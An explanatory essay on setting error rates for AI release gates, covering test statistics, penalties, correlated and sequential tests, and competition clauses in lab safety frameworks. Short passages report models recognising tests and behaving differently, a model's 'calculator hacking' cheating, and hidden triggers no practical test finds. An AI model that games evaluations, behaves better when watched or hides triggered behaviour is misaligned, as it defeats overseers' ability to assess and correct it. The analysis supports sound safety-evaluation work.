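AI evaluations are cheap compared with drug trials, and a successful model can earn a great deal. If the evaluation cost a tenth as much, or the revenue were ten times higher, the ceiling would fall to 0.01%. Training costs don't raise the ceiling, even if they were $1 billion, because the developer has spent that money whether or not it applies for approval.

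Strictly, R should be the extra profit from approval. If running the model cost half the revenue, R would be $2.5 billion and the ceiling would be 0.2%. R would also be smaller if the developer could fix a refused model and release it a few months later, though competition could make even a short delay expensive.

### Making failure more expensive

A regulator can also deter bad applications by charging developers a penalty, F, when it refuses their models. A developer that submits a model it knows to be unsafe then has an expected profit of αR − (1 − α)F − C, which is negative when α is below (C + F)/(R + F).

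In the previous section, the best α was 1.1% with a loss ratio of 100, a base rate of 10% and a distance of 3 between safe and unsafe models. This is 11 times the ceiling in the AI example. The regulator could lower α to 0.1%, but β would rise from 24% to about 54%. Alternatively, the regulator could keep α at 1.1% and charge a penalty of just over $51 million for each refusal. A developer would then still lose money on average by submitting a model it knew to be unsafe.

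Instead of imposing a fine, the regulator could take a deposit and return it on approval, or bar a refused developer from submitting any other model for a while. If the wait would cost the developer $51 million, it would deter as much as the fine. Reviewing every application slowly would also raise C, but it would delay safe models too. Liability lowers R. If a developer expected to pay $4.5 billion in damages after releasing an unsafe model, its gain from approval would fall to $500 million, and the ceiling would rise to 1%.

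Penalties should depend on how much the developer stands to earn. A small company with a safe model worth $20 million would lose money on average by applying if it faced a 24% chance of a $51 million penalty. The $5 million evaluation is already enough to deter the same company from submitting an unsafe model, without any penalty. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) go further in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* and let applicants choose from a menu of fees, rewards and values of α. In a well-designed menu, the choice reveals how confident each applicant is.

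A regulator can also grant the reward in stages. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider applicants who keep collecting data and choose when to stop. They use a running score of the evidence that, if the product is bad, has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. Suppose a developer pays $5 million to enter, earns $100 million from a limited release when the score reaches 100, and earns another $4 billion from a full release at 1,000. An unsafe model would earn on average at most $1 million from the limited release and $4 million from the full release, so the developer couldn't expect a profit however it timed its tests.

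Fees and liability can replace a stricter test only by discouraging applications from developers that suspect their models are unsafe. A developer that mistakenly believes its model is safe will still apply, and a gate with an α of 1.1% will approve that model 11 times as often as one with an α of 0.1%.

### Where the model fits AI badly

That sincere mistake is probably the usual case in AI. A developer may learn from its own tests that a model is unsafe, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but often it doesn't know. The limit of αR/C is supposed to cover uncertain applicants. But when applying is this cheap, an application reveals very little. With an α of 0.025% and a distance of 3, a safe model would pass about 32% of the time, and the developer would gain by applying even if it thought the model had only a 0.24% chance of being safe.

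The 25% that Bates and colleagues recommend for drugs is far too high for a dangerous model. With a loss ratio of 100, the wrong share should be about 1% at most. To guarantee that through incentives alone, a regulator would need an α of about C/100R, or one in 100,000, and at a distance of 3 it would then refuse about 90% of safe models. If the regulator could defend the assumption that 10% of models are unsafe, an α of 1.1% would give a wrong share of only 0.16%. It is better to choose α from the social loss caused by each kind of mistake, then use C/R to check that nobody can profit from submitting a model they know is unsafe.

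The model also leaves out the harm that developers would suffer. If a developer would bear $2 billion of the damage from an unsafe AI model, its gain from approval in the example would be $3 billion, and the ceiling would rise to 0.17%. Customers can also reward safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), AI providers invest in safety because business customers, who lose money when a model fails, will pay more for a safer one. That analysis excludes catastrophic risks, where these incentives are weakest because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

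In a related defence of looser levels, Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug rarely earns blockbuster revenue because doctors and regulators discover that it doesn't work. But an unsafe AI model could sell as well as a safe one until something went wrong.

The most serious mismatch is that AI developers often run the tests themselves. Tetenov assumes that both sides know how the trial produces its data, so that a bad product passes with probability α. A developer that designs its own test can raise that probability without changing the model. It may also test many versions until one passes, which costs little extra if most of the testing cost is fixed. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that a regulator should correct for the number of tests when costs are mostly fixed.

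deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, examines a company that declares which mix of requests its AI system will face and is then tested on that mix. Suppose a model answers harmfully to 0.2% of routine requests and 5% of risky ones, and a fifth of real requests are risky. Its overall rate is 1.16%, above a limit of 1%, and it would get through 300 representative prompts without a harmful answer about 3% of the time. If the developer declared that only one request in 20 was risky, the same model would pass about 27% of the time.

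deVadoss proposes a penalty that grows with the gap between the declared mix and real traffic. No finite penalty makes complete honesty the most profitable choice, but quadrupling it halves the upper limit on how much failure the company can hide. deVadoss tested this only on synthetic data, and it requires someone outside the company to see the real traffic.

Developers can also exploit rules that set several requirements at once. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply the entry-fee model to AI providers that know whether they comply. They prove that a regulator can deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if any random mixture of non-compliant models also counts as non-compliant. Suppose the rules allow harmful answers to at most 1% of biology requests and 1% of hacking requests. One model has a rate of 1.5% on biology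 and zero on hacking, and another has the reverse. A developer that sends each request to one of the two at random has a rate of 0.75% on both and passes, although neither model is any safer. The regulator could close this loophole by treating such mixtures as non-compliant, but would then also turn away some providers that meet both limits with a single model.

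## Designing tests that can meet the chosen rate

Once someone has chosen the error rate α, the developer needs tests that achieve it. Calculating whether a test does so is easy if every prompt is an independent trial and the prompts resemble real use. In practice, prompts overlap, developers test many versions of a model, and a model may behave differently after release.

### How many harmless answers are enough

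If a model answers harmfully with probability p, the chance of no harmful answers in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a test of n prompts produces no harmful answers, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

Kaur applies this reasoning to eight published sets of test prompts. One of the most widely cited, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean run shows only that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of a clean run. To cut that chance to 5%, a tester needs 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight sets. For a harm rate of one in 10,000, the tester needs 29,956.

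*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a one-sided test to decide whether a dangerous ability is absent. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at least as often as some threshold, and a developer can claim absence only if the data reject it. If the model never succeeds, rejecting the null hypothesis at an α of 5% takes 59 trials for a threshold of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

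Even 59 trials can be expensive if each is a long task. But a model that fails all 20 attempts to break into a computer network could still have a success rate of up to 14%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found this problem in several widely cited reports that models lacked an ability. The tests had too little statistical power for the thresholds that the reports' policy claims implied.

A rule that allows no harmful answers also rejects many safe models. The rules in this table all have an α of 5% for a model whose harm rate is at the 1% limit. The last column shows how often each rule rejects a model with a harm rate of 0.1%.

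| Harmful answers allowed | Prompts needed | Safe models refused (β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 | 473 | 8% |
| 2 | 628 | 3% |
| 4 | 913 | 0.2% |

### When safe and unsafe models are close together

The table assumes that a safe model is ten times less harmful than one at the limit. In Kaur's 915-prompt example, described earlier, the safer model answers harmfully half as often as the other, and a clean run has to be 100 times as probable from the safer one. The rarer the harm, the more prompts this takes:

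| Harm rate of the worse model | Harm rate of the safer model | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 92,097 |

In all three rows, the safer model would pass only about 1% of the time, so a developer that wants to approve more safe models has to allow some harmful answers in the test. To separate harm rates of 1% and 0.5% with an α of 5%, it could run about 1,940 prompts and allow up to 12 harmful answers. It would still reject about 18% of models with the 0.5% rate.

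When harms are rare, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean run. Suppose one model gives harmful answers at a rate of one in 1,000 and another at one in 2,000. A clean run on 520 prompts lowers the odds that the tested model is the worse one by 23%, while exactly one harmful answer raises them by 54%. But if the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a clean run is nearly 14 times as probable from the safer model as from the other. Kaur therefore rejects the view that these benchmarks are close to worthless, since they give useful evidence about common harms, though almost none about very rare ones.

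### Better attacks instead of more prompts

Skilled testers can get much stronger evidence from far fewer trials. In Kaur's earlier example, an attack campaign draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. An unsafe model would withstand three independent campaigns only 0.1% of the time and a safe model 73% of the time, so three failed campaigns are 729 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. By comparison, a safe model would have a clean run of 915 prompts only about 1% of the time.

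How strongly a failed attack campaign indicates safety depends on the gap between its success rates against unsafe and safe models. Suppose a cruder campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Five failures of this campaign are only 7.6 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. One failure of the sharper campaign is nine times as probable, so it is stronger evidence of safety. A reader therefore needs to know how often a developer's attacks succeed against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

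A developer can measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking models that it knows have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Breaking all 29 of 29 such models would show with 95% confidence that the attack campaign works at least 90% of the time on models of that kind. The success rate against safe models is harder to measure, because the developer first needs models that it knows are safe.

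A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the reply to the previous one. Another trial requires starting again with a different attacker or a new random seed. Kaur thinks the most likely way for a developer to misuse these formulas in its own favour is to count each message as a separate trial.

### Prompts and tests that overlap

Ordinary prompts may not be independent either. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. If the test finds no harmful answers, the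 upper bound on the harm rate is then roughly 2% instead of 0.57%.

Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five responses from its early model Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. But users receive individual responses, and the share of responses that were harmful could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%, depending on how many of the five were harmful for each of those four prompts.

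Pollanen studies what happens when whole tests overlap. A developer runs k tests of the same requirement and approves any model that passes at least r of them. In the main example, each test passes 30% of flawed models and fails 5% of good ones. As before, there are 100 flawed candidates for every good one, and 99% of approved models should be good.

If the tests err independently and a model must pass them all, eight tests are enough. A flawed model passes all eight about once in 15,000 tries, and a good one passes 66% of the time. But similar tests tend to miss the same flaws. Pollanen represents this by giving each model a hidden score on every test. The *latent correlation* is the share of the variation in those scores that comes from a factor common to all the tests.

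| Latent correlation | Tests needed if a model must pass all | Good models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 9.7% |

These figures come from a mathematical model, not from measurements of real release gates. They also depend on the assumption that good candidates are very rare. If only one candidate in ten were flawed, three independent tests would meet the 99% target.

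A developer can often approve more good models by running more tests and lowering the pass mark. With 20 independent tests, a pass mark of 15 meets the target and lets the developer approve nearly every good model. If the test results have a latent correlation of 0.1, a developer running 40 tests can meet the target with a pass mark of 34 and approve 97% of good models. At a correlation of 0.3, no pass mark meets the target with 40 tests. With 80 tests, the developer would have to require a perfect score, which would mean rejecting 72% of good models.

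Pollanen recommends the most lenient pass mark that meets the target, but only when the tests measure the same requirement. A model that fails a test for help with biological weapons shouldn't be able to make up for it by passing tests on hacking.

Misjudging how test errors correlate can matter more than moving the pass mark. Pollanen considers a team that has 500 versions of a model, ten of them good, and approves only those that pass all 12 tests. About 94% of approved versions are good if the latent correlation is 0.2, but only 62% are if it is 0.4. The team can't learn this correlation from public leaderboards, because it needs to know how often tests are wrong together among flawed models and, separately, among good ones.

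A developer could avoid these assumptions by running the whole gate on models it already knows are flawed. To certify the 99% target, it would need to test about 221,000 such models and have the gate reject every one, even if it had already shown that the gate keeps at least 30% of good models. The number is this large because the target requires an α of about 0.003% and because Pollanen allows the developer to choose among 20 gates after seeing the results.

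### Testing until something passes

Suppose a developer has 20 unsafe checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and tests each one independently with an α of 5%. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, so a developer that releases whichever checkpoint passes will release an unsafe model far more than 5% of the time. Checkpoints from one training run tend to be similar, so the real chance is probably below 64%, but the developer can't assume it is close to 5%.

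The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, is to divide α by the number of tries. With 20 checkpoints, testing each at 0.25% keeps the chance that any unsafe one passes to at most 5%, however closely the results are related. For a limit of 1% and no harmful answers allowed, each checkpoint then needs 597 prompts instead of 299, and β for a model with a harm rate of 0.1% rises from 26% to 45%. The developer must count every checkpoint it tested, including those it discarded.

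If a model has to pass all ten tests for dangerous abilities, α stays at 5% without a correction, because a model that is over the limit in one area gets through only if the test for that area misses it. However, the chance of wrongly refusing a safe model grows with the number of tests. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) calculates that ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound system, produce at least one false rejection about 40% of the time. The developer does need to correct α if it publishes ten separate claims that an ability is absent and wants to limit the chance that any of them is false. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi supply corrections for that purpose.

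A developer can also keep testing one model until it passes. Suppose a gate requires 299 harmless answers in a row, and the developer restarts the count after every harmful answer. A model with a harm rate of 1% is certain to pass eventually, after about 1,900 prompts on average. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* proves more generally that if an ordinary test has at least some fixed chance of a misleading pass each time the developer checks the results, a developer who keeps checking will eventually get one.

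Medical researchers faced the same problem with trials they checked while patients were still enrolling. If they apply a 5% test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of a false positive is about 14%. To keep the total at 5%, they have to test at about the 1.6% level each time. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* credits McPherson with making the problem clear to doctors and giving them a simple table of stricter levels.

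*Sequential tests* let a developer check the results after every prompt by keeping a running score, like the one Chugg and colleagues proposed for staged rewards. To test a limit of 1% against a safe rate of 0.1%, the developer starts with a score of 1. Each harmless answer multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each harmful answer divides it by ten. Each factor is the probability of that answer at the safe rate divided by its probability at the limit. The developer approves the model if the score reaches 20.

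A model with a harm rate of 1% or more has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the test continues. A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 332 prompts, 33 more than in the fixed test, and each harmful answer adds about 254 to the number of harmless answers required. If testing can continue indefinitely, a model with a harm rate of 0.1% always passes eventually, after about 445 prompts on average, compared with 913 for the fixed test that refused only 0.2% of such models. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% for their sequential test when the ability is absent.

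The guarantee depends on choosing the two rates correctly. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, warns that developers must set them conservatively relative to the acceptable limit. If the developer in the example had compared 2% with 0.1%, a model with a harm rate of 1% would have had about a 37% chance of passing.

A developer may not know the probabilities needed to calculate such a score, for instance when another AI model grades the answers. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* instead compares each grade with the grades of earlier failures that looked convincing. A high grade counts as evidence only if few of those failures scored as high. The guarantee holds only if the earlier failures are at least as convincing as the new ones.

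### Errors that more testing doesn't remove

All these calculations assume that the harm rate in tests matches the rate in real use. Suppose the limit is 1% and real users would get harmful answers from a model exactly that often, but the company's less skilled testers get them only 0.3% of the time. The model would pass the 299-prompt test 41% of the time instead of 5%. It would pass larger tests even more often, because they estimate the testers' 0.3% rate more precisely. It would pass the 913-prompt test, which allows four harmful answers, 86% of the time, and a 10,000-prompt test with the same nominal α of 5% almost every time.

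Like OpenAI, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and that bound can be far below what the model can actually do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, changing how testers drew out a model's abilities made much more difference than changing the model version.

Giving a model more compute for each attempt helps, but testers may still miss a better method. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more computing power and repeated tries, yet described its results as a conservative lower bound. It used only one simple *scaffold*, the software through which a model uses tools and works through a task. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, show that estimates can fall further behind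 over time if testers don't add tests for more severe dangers as models improve.

Models that recognise a test are a second source of error. They may behave better than in real use, but *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that they may also behave worse, because they treat actions in a simulation as having no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an evaluation in which about 9% of transcripts from Claude Opus 4.7 included a remark showing awareness of the test. The paper also discusses OpenAI training that reduced deceptive behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

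Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But the comparison doesn't show that suspicion caused the difference, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model guessed that refusing might be the correct response to a test, but went ahead after deciding that this was probably the expected response.

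*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. It also cites evidence that training on information about evaluations may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test. Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore can't rule out that it behaves more safely during tests.

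A test can also be wrong because it differs from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers tried to reduce both this problem and test recognition by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an earlier model. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in real traffic. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

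OpenAI's worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It expected a kind of cheating that it calls calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and found it in 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might fix. Until then, a developer can leave a margin for such errors. If its predictions may be five times too low, it needs to show a harm rate below 0.2% to support a limit of 1%, which takes 1,497 harmless answers instead of 299. If they may be 21 times too low, it needs about 6,300.

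No margin is large enough if harmful behaviour has a trigger that tests almost never include. Suppose a trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts but one in 100 real ones. A developer running 10,000 test prompts would have a 90% chance of never encountering it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that a tester who sees only a model's answers can't reliably estimate the risk in such cases. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone could even build a model whose trigger no practical test would find without a secret key.

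*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) distinguishes average from worst-case behaviour. Testers can estimate how often a model fails across known types of use, and can do so efficiently if those types overlap. But in general they can't certify that the model never fails, because it could make all its mistakes on a small group of inputs that nobody tried. This limits what a developer can claim when one determined attacker could cause a disaster.

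### The floor under α

A developer can include its doubts about the tests in α. Suppose it is 99% sure of each of three assumptions: its testers can draw out the dangerous behaviour, the model doesn't behave better when tested, and the tests match real use. If these doubts are independent, there is about a 3% chance that at least one assumption is wrong. If an unsafe model passes whenever that happens, the true α is 0.97 times the calculated α, plus 3%.

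| Calculated α | Harmless answers needed for a 1% limit | True α |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 299 | 7.9% |
| 1% | 459 | 4.0% |
| 0.1% | 688 | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 917 | 3.0% |

If a test has a 3% chance of being faulty, a developer that reports an α of 0.1% would have a true rate of 3.1%, which is 31 times the reported figure. Running another 229 prompts would lower the true rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Cutting the chance of a faulty test to 1% would lower it to 1.1%.

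Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) about scientific calculations of very small risks, such as the chance that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about one in a million. They considered that chance of a flawed argument realistic, citing an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all were checked as closely as those in leading journals.

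Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability of a risk is extremely low, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any correction will raise the probability. The same reasoning applies to an α of 0.01%, but not to one of 40%.

The 3% in the table is an assumption and may be optimistic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) looks at what happens when reviewers assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine them. Its cautious method adds up the doubts about each claim, so a case that depends on ten claims needs 99.5% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Reviewers can justify that much confidence in few claims about how a model will behave after release.

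The floor also limits how strongly a pass can support release. If an unsafe model passes at least 3% of the time, a pass is at most about 33 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Suppose 10% of models are unsafe. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, release requires a factor of 11, so a pass could still justify it. If it is 1,000 times as bad, release requires a factor of 111, which the test could not reach even with more prompts.

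The developer would then need a different kind of evidence. Suppose two methods each have a calculated α of 1% and a 3% chance of being faulty. If they fail independently, an unsafe model passes both about 0.16% of the time. A shared flaw would make that figure much higher, as with paired drug trials, and a second set of prompts from the same testers would probably share many of the first set's faults. Srivastava suggests examining the model's internal workings, restricting its design and monitoring it after release. Each of these could catch an unsafe model that had behaved well in every test.

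## How competition changes the error rate

A developer with good tests still has to choose a pass mark, usually while rivals are preparing their own models. It can lose customers if it holds back a safe model, while other people suffer most of the harm if it releases an unsafe one. Both incentives push it towards a higher α (the chance that an unsafe model passes) than the public would choose.

### The developer's loss ratio and society's

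In the earlier example, a false refusal cost the developer $1 billion in sales but society only $100 million, because most customers bought a rival's product instead. If no rival sold anything similar, most customers would wait, so the developer would lose only $200 million, but society would lose $1 billion because people would have to do without the model. In both cases, a false approval does $100 billion of damage, of which the developer bears $2 billion. The table shows the loss ratios and the best error rates, again with a base rate of 10% and a distance of 3 between safe and unsafe models.

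| | Developer's L | Society's L | Best α for the developer | Best α for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | 10 | 100 | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| Close rivals | 2 | 1,000 | 16% | 0.11% |

Competition lowers the developer's loss ratio and raises society's, so the developer's preferred error rate goes from about six times society's to about 150 times. The 0.11% figure depends on someone selling a safe substitute, which wouldn't be the case if every developer held back its model at once.

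Competition can also reward caution. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and talented staff. But developers don't publish α, so customers can't see how cautiously it was set or reward developers for it.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level.

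A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The equilibrium safety level depends on what the teams know. The table gives the winner's safety level, capped at 1, for n teams, and the risk of disaster when μ is 1 and e is 0.5. In the table, c is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

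| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (ne) | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | c / (1 + (n − 1)e) | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | Δ / e | 42% | 67% |

In the last row, the second-best team can overtake the leader only by setting its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's level is above Δ/e, the second team would rather win at greater risk than lose more safely. The leader therefore has to lower its level to Δ/e to stay ahead, so it takes large risks when its lead is small.

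Adding teams increases the risk in every row, and so does raising enmity. With e at 1, two teams that know nothing about capabilities would face a 50% risk instead of none. *Racing to the precipice* reaches the same general conclusions, and adds that extra teams and enmity increase the risk most when risk-taking matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that information about capabilities can increase the risk, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by cutting corners. In this example, though, the risk is somewhat lower when teams know everybody's capability than when they know only their own.

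The model fits a single race for a decisive prize better than it fits a market where several companies release new models every few months. It also assumes that teams choose their disaster risk directly, whereas real developers save time by testing less or accepting weaker evidence. Later models have relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers divide the market in proportion to their speed, and customers abandon a developer if they learn that it ignored safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a setback affects only the developer that neglected safety, which is a reasonable assumption for a product that fails its buyers but not for a disaster that harms everyone.

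### A later model with a different view of openness

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons for labs to race: a lab that moves faster improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger it creates. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI models more capable.

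In Gan's illustration, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound them all and served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The labs' joint interests leave out harm to everyone else, so even the slower pace may be faster than the public would want.

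Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe, for a lab to accept it. Without the contest for the prize, a reduction of 0.0075 would be enough, but a racing lab would require 0.083, about 11 times as much. This difference illustrates how the prize can matter much more than the fact that labs share the danger. It isn't a measurement, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the labs race at the assumed speed.

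Gan seems to disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about openness, but their models cover different kinds of it. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use their work, while Gan's labs share the work itself. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, the labs would slow to the joint pace because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest. Gan also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. None of this settles whether developers should publish their gates' error rates, from which a rival would learn little about how capable their next model is.

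### Why the laxest gate matters most

Suppose ten developers each have an unsafe model, and each developer's gate has a 1% chance (α) of approving it for release. If the gates' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten models is released is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. To hold that chance to 1%, each developer would need an α of about 0.1%.

Suppose nine developers have an α of 0.1% and the tenth has an α of 10%. The chance that at least one unsafe model is released is 10.8%. If the first nine cut their α to zero, the chance would fall only to 10%. If the tenth instead cut its α to 1%, the chance would fall to 1.9%. For a harm that requires only one unsafe model, such as help with a biological weapon, most of the risk comes from the developer with the highest α.

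Developers' errors probably overlap, since they use similar tests and look for similar dangers. If half of each gate's 1% error rate came from a flaw that all ten share, the chance of at least one unsafe release would be about 5.4%. If the whole 1% did, the chance would be 1%. Shared flaws lower this chance across ten gates because one failure is enough to do the harm, but they raise the error rate within a single gate, where an unsafe model has to get past every test.

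However, when errors are correlated, a shared flaw can lead to the release of all ten unsafe models at once. Correlation doesn't change the average number of unsafe releases, which is 0.1, so it doesn't reduce harms that grow with the number of people using unsafe models.

An α of 0.1% may also be unachievable. In the earlier example, a 3% chance of faulty tests kept the true error rate at about 3% or more. If ten gates each had an α of 3% and their faults were independent, at least one would release an unsafe model 26% of the time.

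### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Several developers account for competition in their safety frameworks. They assess *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and count rivals' models as part of that baseline. Williams and colleagues, writing for GovAI, found explicit or implicit references to this approach in at least six of the 13 frameworks published by October 2025.

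The clause OpenAI added in April 2025 lets it reduce the safeguards it requires in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasons that the rival's release would limit how much risk OpenAI's own safeguards could remove.

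Under a passage of the same framework that has attracted less attention, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore make it easier for a model to get ordinary approval, without any announcement. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as its foundation for managing the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document.

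Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation.

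In its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused and its rivals did not, the least careful of them would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened.

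Anthropic's policy includes promises that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If all the rivals at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to. If a close rival has weak protections, which is the case that matters most here, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. This is a stronger internal check than the one in OpenAI's clause.

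Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September but kept the idea. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company can consider other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also treat its security as adequate if it matches that of similar models. Google's reason is that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Google doesn't promise to announce when a rival's conduct affects a decision, or to stay ahead of that rival. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the new version better overall but still dependent on internal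 judgement, with little outside accountability.

### The objections to these clauses

The clauses rest on the reasonable idea that stronger safeguards on one model may not protect anyone if a terrorist can already get help from another. Williams and colleagues reply that a company has to establish three difficult things before it can act on this idea. It has to know that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, which developers struggle to determine even for their own models. It has to know that the rival's safeguards are weaker, although the rival may keep some of them secret. And it has to show that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk.

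This last claim holds for deliberate misuse only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using the two together. It usually fails for accidents, because harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of users. It is weakest for loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could double the total risk.

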